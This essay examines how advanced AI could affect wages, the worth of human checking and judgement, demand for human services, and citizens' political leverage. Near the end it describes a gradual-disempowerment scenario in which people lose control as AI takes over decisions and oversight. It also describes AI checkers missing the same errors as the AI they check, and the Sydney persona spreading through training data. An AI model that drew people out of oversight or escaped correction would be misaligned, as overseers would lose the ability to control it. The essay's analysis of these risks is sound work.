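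Even the total is less secure than the island argument suggests. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy in which computers do nothing, but workers today already live with a good deal of automation and would want to know whether they would be better off than they are now. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

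The islanders also need tools, which Restrepo leaves out. If investors can earn more from robots than from tractors, they will stop paying for tractors unless farm workers accept a smaller share of the harvest. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots run one sector entirely and people work with equipment in another. When robots improve, investors move money out of the equipment until what remains earns as much as robots do. If capital gets a third of the income in the human sector, and robots become four times as productive while nothing else improves, wages halve. To keep wages from falling, the technology that makes workers more productive has to improve at least half as fast as the robots.

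I find this the most worrying objection because it applies even if nothing runs out, as long as robots are a better investment than tools for human workers.

### Below the price of food

Wages could fall much further if people and AI compete for a resource in fixed supply. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates a roughly one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

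In the short run, ordinary equipment would be scarce, because copying an AI worker is quick but doubling the American railway network would take decades of planning and permits. In a standard model where labour gets two-thirds of income, adding nine AI workers for every human without adding equipment would cut wages by just over half. Wages would then recover as factories and railways caught up, and Barnett thinks faster innovation could push them above their original level for many years.

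Land is different, because investment can't produce more of it. Barnett's formula for output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labour of both kinds, K is equipment, W is land and other fixed resources, A is now the level of technology, and a, b and c add up to 1. If labour and equipment both grow n-fold and land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by n^(−c).

How far wages fall depends heavily on c. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. With c at 0.05, a thousandfold increase in labour and equipment lowers wages by 29%, and a millionfold increase halves them. Technology that doubled productivity would offset that halving. Scarce land alone is therefore unlikely to make wages collapse soon, unless land is much harder to replace than this formula assumes. Energy looks even less scarce, since sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface more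 than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

Barnett argues that technology can't keep wages up forever, because productivity can't grow indefinitely. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding workers to the same land lowers pay, as it did for most of history. Back then, when wages fell below subsistence, people starved, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AI workers need electricity rather than food, so they could keep working at wages too low to feed a person.

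This argument is convincing about where wages would end up if AI kept multiplying, but it gives little indication of when they would get there. Barnett's odds for the next 20 years are a personal judgement and don't follow from the formula.

Smith accepts that comparative advantage protects people only while something limits AI that doesn't also limit them. Compute is such a limit, because human brains don't run on chips, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. If the owners of data centres could turn ever more electricity into profitable AI, they might outbid people for the energy to heat homes and grow crops. Smith points out that big farms already take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He expects governments to prevent mass starvation and suggests limiting the resources that data centres can use. He also thinks chips may stay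 scarce, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years.

People whose wages fell below subsistence wouldn't necessarily go hungry. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people would also have income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so they have an interest in an optimistic forecast. Whether the forecast comes true depends on who owns the compute.

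### When AI keeps getting cheaper

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each job eventually settles at a fixed level. For now, AI is still getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year.

Wages wouldn't have to fall if jobs came to need less compute. Suppose every job needed half as much. An hour of the cook's work would save 5 units of compute instead of 10, but each unit would do twice as much and add $6 to output instead of $3, so the cook would still earn $30. The labour share would fall faster, though, because H would be half as big.

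Problems arise when some jobs get cheaper to automate and others don't. If cooking alone took a thirteenth as much compute to automate, the most a cook could earn would drop from $30 to about $2.30. Cooks who could become plumbers might be fine, provided plumbing was still expensive to automate and not too many other people became plumbers too.

Some of Smith's readers objected that AI would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith answered that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so its opportunity cost keeps rising "without limit". He is right that compute will always have some other use. But in Restrepo's model, the value of an extra unit of compute falls as compute accumulates, then levels off above zero. Wages therefore stay above zero too, but they don't keep rising.

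Thompson and colleagues think compute may not grow as much as Restrepo assumes. Chip performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. If total compute stopped at 10^26, the ceiling on the labour share would never fall below 50%. They also cite research on computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

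If AI is a thousand times too expensive for a task, halving its cost every year would make it competitive in ten years. Costs in some areas have fallen much faster. At Epoch AI's figure of a thirteenfold fall per year, it would take less than three years. However, that figure is for answering test questions, and a firm that wants to automate an inspection line also has to buy and install cameras.

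Two economics commentators at Empiricrafting discussed whether much can be learned about the next hundred years from Restrepo's results, which describe what happens as compute grows forever. One had given a 70% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI, and raised it to 71% after reading the paper.

### If robots never learn plumbing

Physical work such as plumbing might stay expensive to automate for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) modifies Restrepo's model to reflect Moravec's point that thinking is easier for machines than handling things. In the modified model, half of output depends on mental work and half on physical work, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work.

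| Year | Mental work | Physical work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | 100% |
| 11.5 | AI | People | 50% |
| 100 | AI | AI | 0% |

AI can take over physical work after about 92 years. If no amount of compute could replace physical workers, the labour share would stay at 50% permanently.

The dates are only illustrative. Bara assumes that compute grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every ten months instead, the 92 years would shrink to about 22. The example also has only half a million full-time workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace.

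Restrepo lets α differ between jobs by any amount, so Bara is wrong to present this as dropping an assumption in Restrepo's model that all tasks cost the same to automate. The labour share in Bara's model stays above zero only if α is infinite for some essential job, or if compute stops growing. It is hard to see why α would be infinite for plumbing, since a human does it with a finite brain and little energy. A very large but finite α would delay the labour share's fall towards zero, and that delay would matter a great deal to plumbers alive today.

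### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but many still lost their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008), says that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and fewer than two million in 1924. There was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it "did not pay for their feed".

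The standard reassurance about technology is that lower prices leave customers with more money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that one could have said the same about horses a century ago. The economist Wassily Leontief drew the parallel with human workers in 1966. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85% between 1910 and 1960, and Leontief's warning seemed to be coming true for people by 1982, when unemployment passed 10%. The long rise in unemployment then stopped, and his forecast failed. But the machines of the 1980s couldn't do most human jobs, so the failure is little evidence about what would happen with machines that can.

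In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replies to Barnett that people are in a better position than horses were. An engine was about a hundred times better than a horse at everything horses did, so horses had nothing to specialise in. AI might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists, and that unevenness gives people something to trade. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. And people own the AI, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

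These differences are real, but they don't remove the ceiling on pay. Restrepo's model already allows AI to be much better at some jobs than at others, and each person's pay is still limited by what it would cost to replace them. That includes a person who drives a tractor, since an AI can drive one too. Tabarrok acknowledges that producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises. He thinks the worst case would be robots that replaced many workers without making the world much richer.

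The argument about ownership is stronger, and it has more to do with income than with wages. Nobody gave the horses shares in Ford.

The horse comparison also shows that spending on an old-fashioned service can continue even when most of the jobs disappear. Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses has risen and fallen since cars arrived but has not approached zero. Much of it now goes on riding for pleasure, and people may likewise pay extra for human company or performance. That market could be large without employing most of the people who want to work in it.

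### A slope or a cliff

Wages could reach the same ceiling in very different ways. Restrepo considers a worker, such as a bookkeeper, who can do several tasks that AI takes over one at a time. If compute is the limit, AI can already do all the tasks, but it becomes worth using only as compute gets cheaper, starting with the least demanding tasks. Workers move gradually to the remaining tasks, and their pay dips for a while, then recovers as the rest of the economy grows. Their pay has reached the ceiling by the time AI starts on the last task, so it doesn't drop suddenly.

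If algorithms are what limits automation, there is plenty of compute but nobody knows how to automate the last task. Suppose bookkeepers earn $80 an hour because only people can explain a tax bill to a worried client, and the compute to replace them would cost $30 an hour. When somebody works out how to automate the task, the bookkeepers' pay falls to $30 at once. They earned the extra $50 only because they were the bottleneck, so high pay can be a sign that a job is about to lose most of its value.

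Lichtenberg sees a resemblance between a transition limited by algorithms and 2026, when electricians and plumbers were earning large premiums. Construction workers on data centres earned about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. Such a transition would raise builders' pay, but so would any building boom. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting the automation of some tasks and algorithms limiting others.

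### Wages and jobs in 2026

American workers' share of income has reached a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

There are also signs of trouble for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring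 decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reported that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI presumably caused at least part of that decline.

Nearly every model of full automation predicts a fall in labour's share of income, including models in which wages soar, so a falling share can't show whether people will end up rich or unable to buy food. The share also falls for ordinary reasons, such as a good year for profits. The figures on young workers measure employment, but the models differ mainly in what they predict about pay. A firm that stops hiring beginners may be paying its experienced staff more.

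Better data on today's economy wouldn't entirely settle what people would earn after full automation. In one calculation that Trammell and Korinek discuss, wages rise as automation spreads, then fall to a low level once it is complete. They show that a much higher final wage fits the same present-day figures equally well, because nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines can replace everyone.

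Restrepo's ceiling on wages could be tested in single occupations before AI can do every job. If AI can fully replace a kind of worker, pay in that occupation should follow the price of the compute needed to do the job. If that price falls thirteenfold in a year and pay hardly changes, either AI can't yet do the whole job or customers are paying for something besides the work.

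## Checking, judgement and services people want from people

Even if AI could do every job more cheaply, customers might still pay people to check its work, to add their own judgement to it, or to provide services that customers prefer to get from a person. Each of these roles would keep human labour valuable only under certain conditions, and most of those conditions get harder to meet as AI improves.

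### The price of being sure

Restrepo concluded that human workers wouldn't be missed in an economy run by AGI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply that "humans will indeed be missed", because somebody has to make sure the machines' work is good.

Their argument compares two costs. The cost of getting AI to do a task falls as computers improve. The cost of getting a person to check the result is

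cost of checking = wage × time until the result can be judged ÷ experience

and this falls much more slowly. A picture takes a few seconds to judge, which Catalini and colleagues think is why chatbots and image generators caught on first. A business strategy may take five years to prove itself, and an expert who vouched for it would want payment for carrying the risk. As AI does more and longer tasks, people can check a shrinking share of them.

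A scarce skill doesn't guarantee anyone a job, because firms can also skip the check. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do so where nobody holds them liable for the damage. They measure the work that slips through as

unchecked bad work = (1 − share that is good anyway) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work

Suppose AI does 1,000 tasks and gets 95% of them right. People check 600 and catch every mistake in those, so 20 mistakes get through. If AI does 10,000 tasks and people still check only 600, then 470 mistakes get through.

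Catalini and colleagues say that the amount of checking people can do strictly limits the value of AI's work. But in the second case the 9,400 unchecked tasks include 8,930 good results and 470 bad ones, so they are worth having unless a bad result does at least 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be true of bridge designs but hardly of advertising slogans. Human checking could therefore be essential for dangerous work without limiting the whole economy.

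People can sometimes check work they couldn't have done. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them, even if a computer took weeks to find them. Catalini and colleagues give protein structures and mathematical proofs as other examples of work that is easy to check. However, machines can often check such work easily too. A computer checked the steps of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, and people mainly had to make sure that it proved the theorem they cared about.

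Something missing is much harder to notice than something wrong. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored medical advice from AI on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A doctor can cross out a bad suggestion, but to spot a missing one, they have to think of it independently, which is close to doing the work again.

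Careful checking can also mislead the checker. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23. The difference is large, though it comes from few cases. The doctors who thought a source supported the AI had read the evidence, as a checker should, but may have misread it in the same way as the AI.

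### Machines checking machines

AI can do the checking too, and Catalini and colleagues accept that this will become cheaper than hiring a person. But they object that an AI checker trained similarly to the AI it checks will miss the same mistakes and give the firm false confidence.

Suppose AI gets 500 tasks wrong. An independent AI checker that misses one mistake in ten lets 50 through. If the checker tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes the first AI makes, it might miss six in ten and let 300 through. A person who misses three in ten lets 150 through, which is worse than the independent checker but better than the one that resembles the first AI. People therefore keep this job only if they notice mistakes that every affordable machine would miss.

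Catalini and colleagues assume that machines share blind spots but don't measure how much those blind spots overlap. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence, since they also had AI models review one another's medical advice. Teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing themselves, though only with a strong model as the final reviewer. A firm can therefore get some independence without hiring anyone, but not complete independence, because the companies train their models on much of the same human writing. But that writing contains human mistakes, so human checkers probably share some of the blind spots.

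A recent project shows how little checking people may end up doing. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found, read and combined experiments on people working with AI. The agents screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different family of models checked further samples. The researchers describe their review as a "sanity check" and say the project needs larger independent audits. Even a much larger audit would cover only a small fraction of what the agents read.

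Catalini and colleagues also give two reasons to expect human checkers to become less useful. First, people learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the tasks beginners used to learn on. Second, each time an expert corrects an AI, the correction can help train the AI that replaces the expert. Catalini and colleagues suggest training people on simulated work, but admit that AI could automate any task that a simulation captures perfectly.

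They expect some experts to earn money by accepting liability for AI's work. But accepting liability mainly requires enough money to pay for failures. An insurance company could do that and use AI to set its prices, so much of this income might go to people who own capital and don't check any of the work.

### Overruling a better judge

A person could make decisions jointly with a machine instead of just checking it for mistakes. The pair can make better decisions than the machine alone only if the person is right about some things the machine gets wrong, and has a good enough idea of which things those are.

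Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor alone would get 70 right, including six of the ten the AI gets wrong. Together they would get 96 right if she always knew when to overrule the AI. If she were wrong about all ten, she could not improve on the AI's 90.

In practice, she doesn't know when to overrule it. She is right and the AI is wrong about six patients, while the reverse is true for 26. Suppose she has good instincts, and insists on her own diagnosis for five of the six but only ten of the 26. Together they get 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 right, which is 15 more than she would get alone but five fewer than the AI would.

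When the doctor and the AI disagreed, she kept her own diagnosis 83% of the time when she was right and only 38% of the time when she was wrong. That wasn't enough to improve on the AI's accuracy, because the AI was right in most of their disagreements. Improving on the AI gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If a new version diagnoses 98 of 100 patients correctly, and she is right about one of the other two, a single mistaken objection cancels out everything she can add.

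Chanda and colleagues' doctors were in much the same position. The last two rows of this table follow from the counts in their paper.

| Who decides | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Doctors who have seen the AI's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| AI alone | 644 (87.5%) |
| Doctors who always know whether to trust the AI | 692 (94.0%) |

In the 171 cases where the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. In only 48 cases were they right and the AI wrong, and they kept their own answer in 65% of those. The AI they saw used a Llama model and was not particularly strong. With GPT-5 instead, the same system got 93% on a larger set of similar questions.

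### From chess to hotel reviews

Chess used to be the best example of people and computers working well together. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs now play worse with a human partner than alone.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

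One team of researchers used the same set-up for different tasks, with these results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, human-AI partnerships work best when the human is better at the task than the AI, which would almost never be true with a superintelligence.

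AutoAnalysis repeats the 2024 analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, using almost entirely new studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether people improved on its results. The others could only measure whether AI helped people.

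People and AI together tended to do better when they did separate parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this may reflect other differences between the experiments. Dividing the work could plausibly help because nobody has to decide whether to believe the person or the AI. But it improves the result only if the person does some part better than the AI would. Otherwise, the person can only save the AI some time.

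### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

Medicine is a good place to look for useful human judgement, because doctors are highly trained and their mistakes can be serious. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which access helped more. The 92 doctors in that trial decided how to manage patients' care, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points.

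Models newer than GPT-4 haven't closed the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone. Wu and colleagues had 101 American doctors write plans for the kind of cases that generalists refer to specialists. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but worse than the leading models alone. They averaged fewer than two exchanges with the AI per case and often left out its good suggestions.

If those doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's alone. So the doctors knew some useful things that the AI had left out. Two lists of treatment steps are easier to combine than two conflicting diagnoses, because nobody has to overrule anybody. Doctors might therefore keep improving treatment plans after they had stopped improving diagnoses. But they would still have to compete with a second AI,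 which could also add missing steps.

The largest reported gap between AI and doctors comes from a study in *Science* that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced in October. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system starts with limited information, decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as the answers come in, with a simulated panel of medical experts debating each step.

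The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the scores:

| Cases | Microsoft's system | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and didn't show whether patients would be better off. In an earlier study using records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital, an OpenAI model also matched and often beat the doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

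Microsoft's scores are for AI and doctors working separately, but they suggest that a generalist would find it hard to improve on the system's diagnoses. The system gets 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If a doctor with reference materials is right about 36% of those, the doctor would correctly diagnose six patients the system gets wrong, but would also be wrong about 53 of the 83 it gets right. Even a doctor who overruled the system in all six of the first group would help overall only by wrongly overruling it in no more than five of the 53. A specialist might well be that selective, or might be right more often.

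The simulated panel can also provide second opinions, and useful disagreement, without more people. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the Microsoft study, found that organising a model's work this way raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

### Nostalgic jobs

Customers may want a person even when they know the machine is better. Economists call the resulting work "nostalgic jobs", a term associated with Korinek and Juelfs. The podcast *Why Nostalgic Jobs are Safe Jobs* describes these as roles that AI could technically fill but society still gives to people, such as those in medicine, art and customer service. Korinek and Juelfs's paper *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* considers how society should allocate work and income if machines drive wages down. It argues for phasing out work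 gradually, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs.

The word "nostalgic" can make the wish to be helped by a person sound more sentimental than it is. Someone might want a nurse who knows what pain is like, or a teacher whose approval is hard to win, and neither wish has much to do with the past.

Live music shows that such demand can survive a cheap and excellent substitute. In an interview published by the American think tank EIG (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek points out that people can listen to almost any recording for very little money and still pay to hear bands play. Bars all over the country have live bands, even some terrible ones, so the demand isn't limited to stars like Taylor Swift. But it didn't protect every musician. Cinemas employed orchestras to accompany silent films and stopped when films came with sound.

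Experiments suggest that people often care whether a person or an AI made something, even when they can't tell which did. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart and rated the AI poems higher, but they rated a poem lower if they were told that AI had written it. In a study of emotional support published the same year, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but people felt less heard once they knew a message was from AI.

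These results show that a label can change how much people like something, but not how much extra they would pay for the human version year after year. People in an experiment can rate the human version higher without paying for it, whereas a human therapist might cost a hundred times as much as an artificial one.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if an AI were better by a large enough margin. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch". In his view, enough computing power can make up for whatever the machine lacks, though it may sometimes be too expensive to be worth it. The cost of that computing power would then cap the human's pay.

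Restrepo is persuasive about the sick child, because the parents want the child to get better and the human touch is only one way of helping. He is less persuasive when customers care who provides the service. Someone who wants to hear her friend's daughter play the violin can't get that from any amount of compute. AI can compete in such cases only if customers change what they want. The ceiling on wages doesn't apply, and pay depends on how much customers care about who does the work.

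Many jobs combine tasks a machine could do with tasks people want a person to do. For example, a machine could diagnose a patient and a nurse could break the bad news. That would leave work for people who are kind and good at listening, but the work would require much less medical training, so more people could compete for it.

### Eighteen hours of attention

People could earn a lot by providing human company and performances in a rich economy. If total income grew tenfold and customers spent 5% of it on services they wanted from people, the workers would earn half of today's total income, about what all American employees earn now. But the money would come mostly from the machines' owners, and it might go to only a few workers.

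Customers' time also limits the number of jobs. Suppose a worker can give 30 hours of individual attention a week, and the average adult wants five, whether as care, teaching, advice or conversation. One worker can then serve six adults, so about 17% of adults could have such a job. For 60% of adults to have one, roughly the share with jobs in the United States today, the average adult would have to want 18 hours a week. Performing to an audience employs even fewer people for the same amount of customers' time, because a pianist who plays to fifty people takes up fifty hours of listening for every hour of work.

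Eighteen hours isn't impossible, particularly if the old and the very young need much more than the average. Rich families used to keep several servants each, but mostly to cook and clean, and a family with robots wouldn't need people for that.

Catalini and colleagues expect demand to come partly from status. They argue that once machines can make everything else cheaply, people will pay for human time to show off, because it will still be scarce. This would work for famous people but is less likely to work for everyone else. If millions of people had lost their other jobs, ordinary human attention would be easier to hire than ever, and paying for it would bring little status because everybody could afford it.

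Demand for human services also depends on customers being able to tell that a person is providing them, which they often can't do online. Catalini and colleagues propose digital signatures that prove a person took part in making something, but a signature can't easily prove how much the person did. A human therapist, for example, could repeat what an AI said through an earpiece. Some clients might be happy with good advice from a friendly person, while others would feel cheated because they were paying for someone to understand them.

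In-person services are safer for now because no robot can pass for a human at close range. If robots could, waiters might also need certificates proving they are human, though customers might stop asking for them. Today's experiments study people who grew up with human teachers and friends, so they can't show what people raised partly by machines would want.

### Choosing what the machine is for

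People can also have authority over what AI does without being good at any of the work. Suppose a woman with cancer has to choose between a treatment that would give her an extra year of life and one that would leave her well enough to travel. An AI might know the odds better than any doctor and predict which choice she would regret less. The decision is still hers because it is her life, and her right to make it doesn't depend on how much she knows about oncology.

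Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep settling conflicts between values, as well as checking work and accepting liability. But people who check AI's work are useful only while they catch things that machines miss, whereas a patient's right to choose treatment doesn't depend on choosing better than a machine. People mostly make decisions about their own lives without being paid, so this kind of authority could survive the end of paid work but wouldn't replace the income. Whether people could keep similar authority over governments also depends on who has power.

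The patient doesn't need to understand the treatment to choose it, just as a passenger who can't drive can still tell the taxi driver where to go. But while the passenger will notice if the taxi stops at the wrong house, the patient might not notice if the AI left a third treatment off the list. She would choose freely between the two treatments she had heard of, but the AI would already have made the more important choice by leaving out the third.

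## Whether people who are not needed would keep political power

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and staff hospitals. Some writers expect governments to care less about people's rights once they can manage without people. A patient, for example, can choose her own treatment only as long as somebody upholds her right to choose, and that is mostly the government's job.

### Why rulers look after people

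The argument has five steps.

1. To stay in power, a government needs money, a working economy, officials and armed force.
2. Until now, people have supplied most of these.
3. People who supply something can withhold it, so the government has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content.
4. Advanced AI and robots could supply the same things.
5. A government that used them would lose this reason to look after people.

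| What a government needs | How people can withhold it | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strikes | AI and robots |
| Taxes | Evasion and tax revolts | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | Refusing orders | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Officials | Delays, leaks and resignations | AI administrators |

Some historical cases support the third step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and democracy followed about two generations later. The effect can be quicker when a ruler depends on soldiers, who, unlike obedient robots, can refuse to shoot. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped shooting at protesters and joined them, and within days Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, was dead.

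The conclusion is only that governments would lose one reason to look after people. They may have others, such as law, habit or ordinary decency. A government might also stop needing soldiers long before it stopped needing taxpayers. It could then break up any protest but would still be vulnerable to a general strike.

### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect employers to stop hiring beginners and then lay off increasingly senior staff. Once governments and companies earned their money from AI, they would have no incentive to invest in ordinary people. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed.

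Political scientists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* reports a definition by Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the money, it goes directly to the state, and few people work to produce it. Income from AI would fit only the last part well, because much of the money would come from customers at home, and it would go to companies before the government taxed it. A government that relied on a few AI companies would have to keep those companies happy, even if it could ignore everybody else.

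A resource can supply much of a government's revenue while making up a small part of the economy. Drago and Laine quote the sociologist Miguel Centeno on Chile, where nitrate and iodine made up 14% of the economy in 1900 but supplied half of the government's revenue. Peru earned so much from guano, the seabird droppings it sold as fertiliser, that it abolished other taxes. AI might likewise become the easiest thing to tax while most people still have jobs.

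Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods instead. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money, and AI profits would be more dangerous to democracy if a government received them than if they were spread among many owners.

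Norway is the usual counterexample. Raw materials made up 62% of its exports in 2010, compared with 50% of Russia's (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). One explanation, from the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whom Drago and Laine also quote, is that countries living off the same export develop similar governments unless they built a strong state before the money arrived. All Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, decades before Norway found its oil in 1969.

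Botswana is harder to explain this way. It became independent in 1966 and discovered diamonds the next year, and its share of raw materials was even higher than Norway's, at 66%. It has still held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 the party that had always governed lost one and handed over power.

Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, says that strong institutions can prevent the resource curse, but that resource wealth tends to weaken them because governments don't need to tax people. In the economic version of the curse, oil crowds out manufacturing. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) finds that the experience of Norway, Australia and Chile doesn't support this version, but a country could avoid losing its manufacturing and still have rulers who answer to nobody.

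No oil state has been able to do without its people entirely. Norwegians still pay high taxes, serve in the army and run the hospitals. Norway's democracy is therefore not proof that democracy would survive if the government needed nobody.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel to a society that does not need its citizens' work, and they complicate the argument. Citizens make up only about a tenth of Qatar's population, and migrants do most of the work. The country would stop functioning within days if the migrants left, yet citizens have far more legal protection than migrants do and receive generous benefits. Being needed as a group does little to help workers whom employers can easily replace individually. Qatar's citizens show that people can live comfortably without being needed if the state treats them as members, but they have little say in who governs them.

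### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI disobeyed an order and nobody staged a coup. They think the economy, culture and government have served people fairly well partly because none could run without people. If AI replaced people a little at a time, all three could drift away from what people want.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, so companies make what people want to buy. Most consumers get their money from work. If people's spending doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, they would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to 1.4%, and most companies could ignore them.

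Somebody would have to do the rest of the spending. If a few people owned the AI companies, the economy would still serve human wishes, but only theirs. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners lost it too. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to hand over more and more decisions, because companies that insisted on human oversight would be slower than their competitors. Owners can dismiss a human manager who performs badly, but dismissing an AI would be little use if they couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones and every available replacement was another AI.

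Ideas have needed people to spread them, which has helped limit harmful ones. A sect that persuades all its members to starve themselves soon dies out. If AI systems also wrote, recommended and passed on ideas, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character with little prompting.

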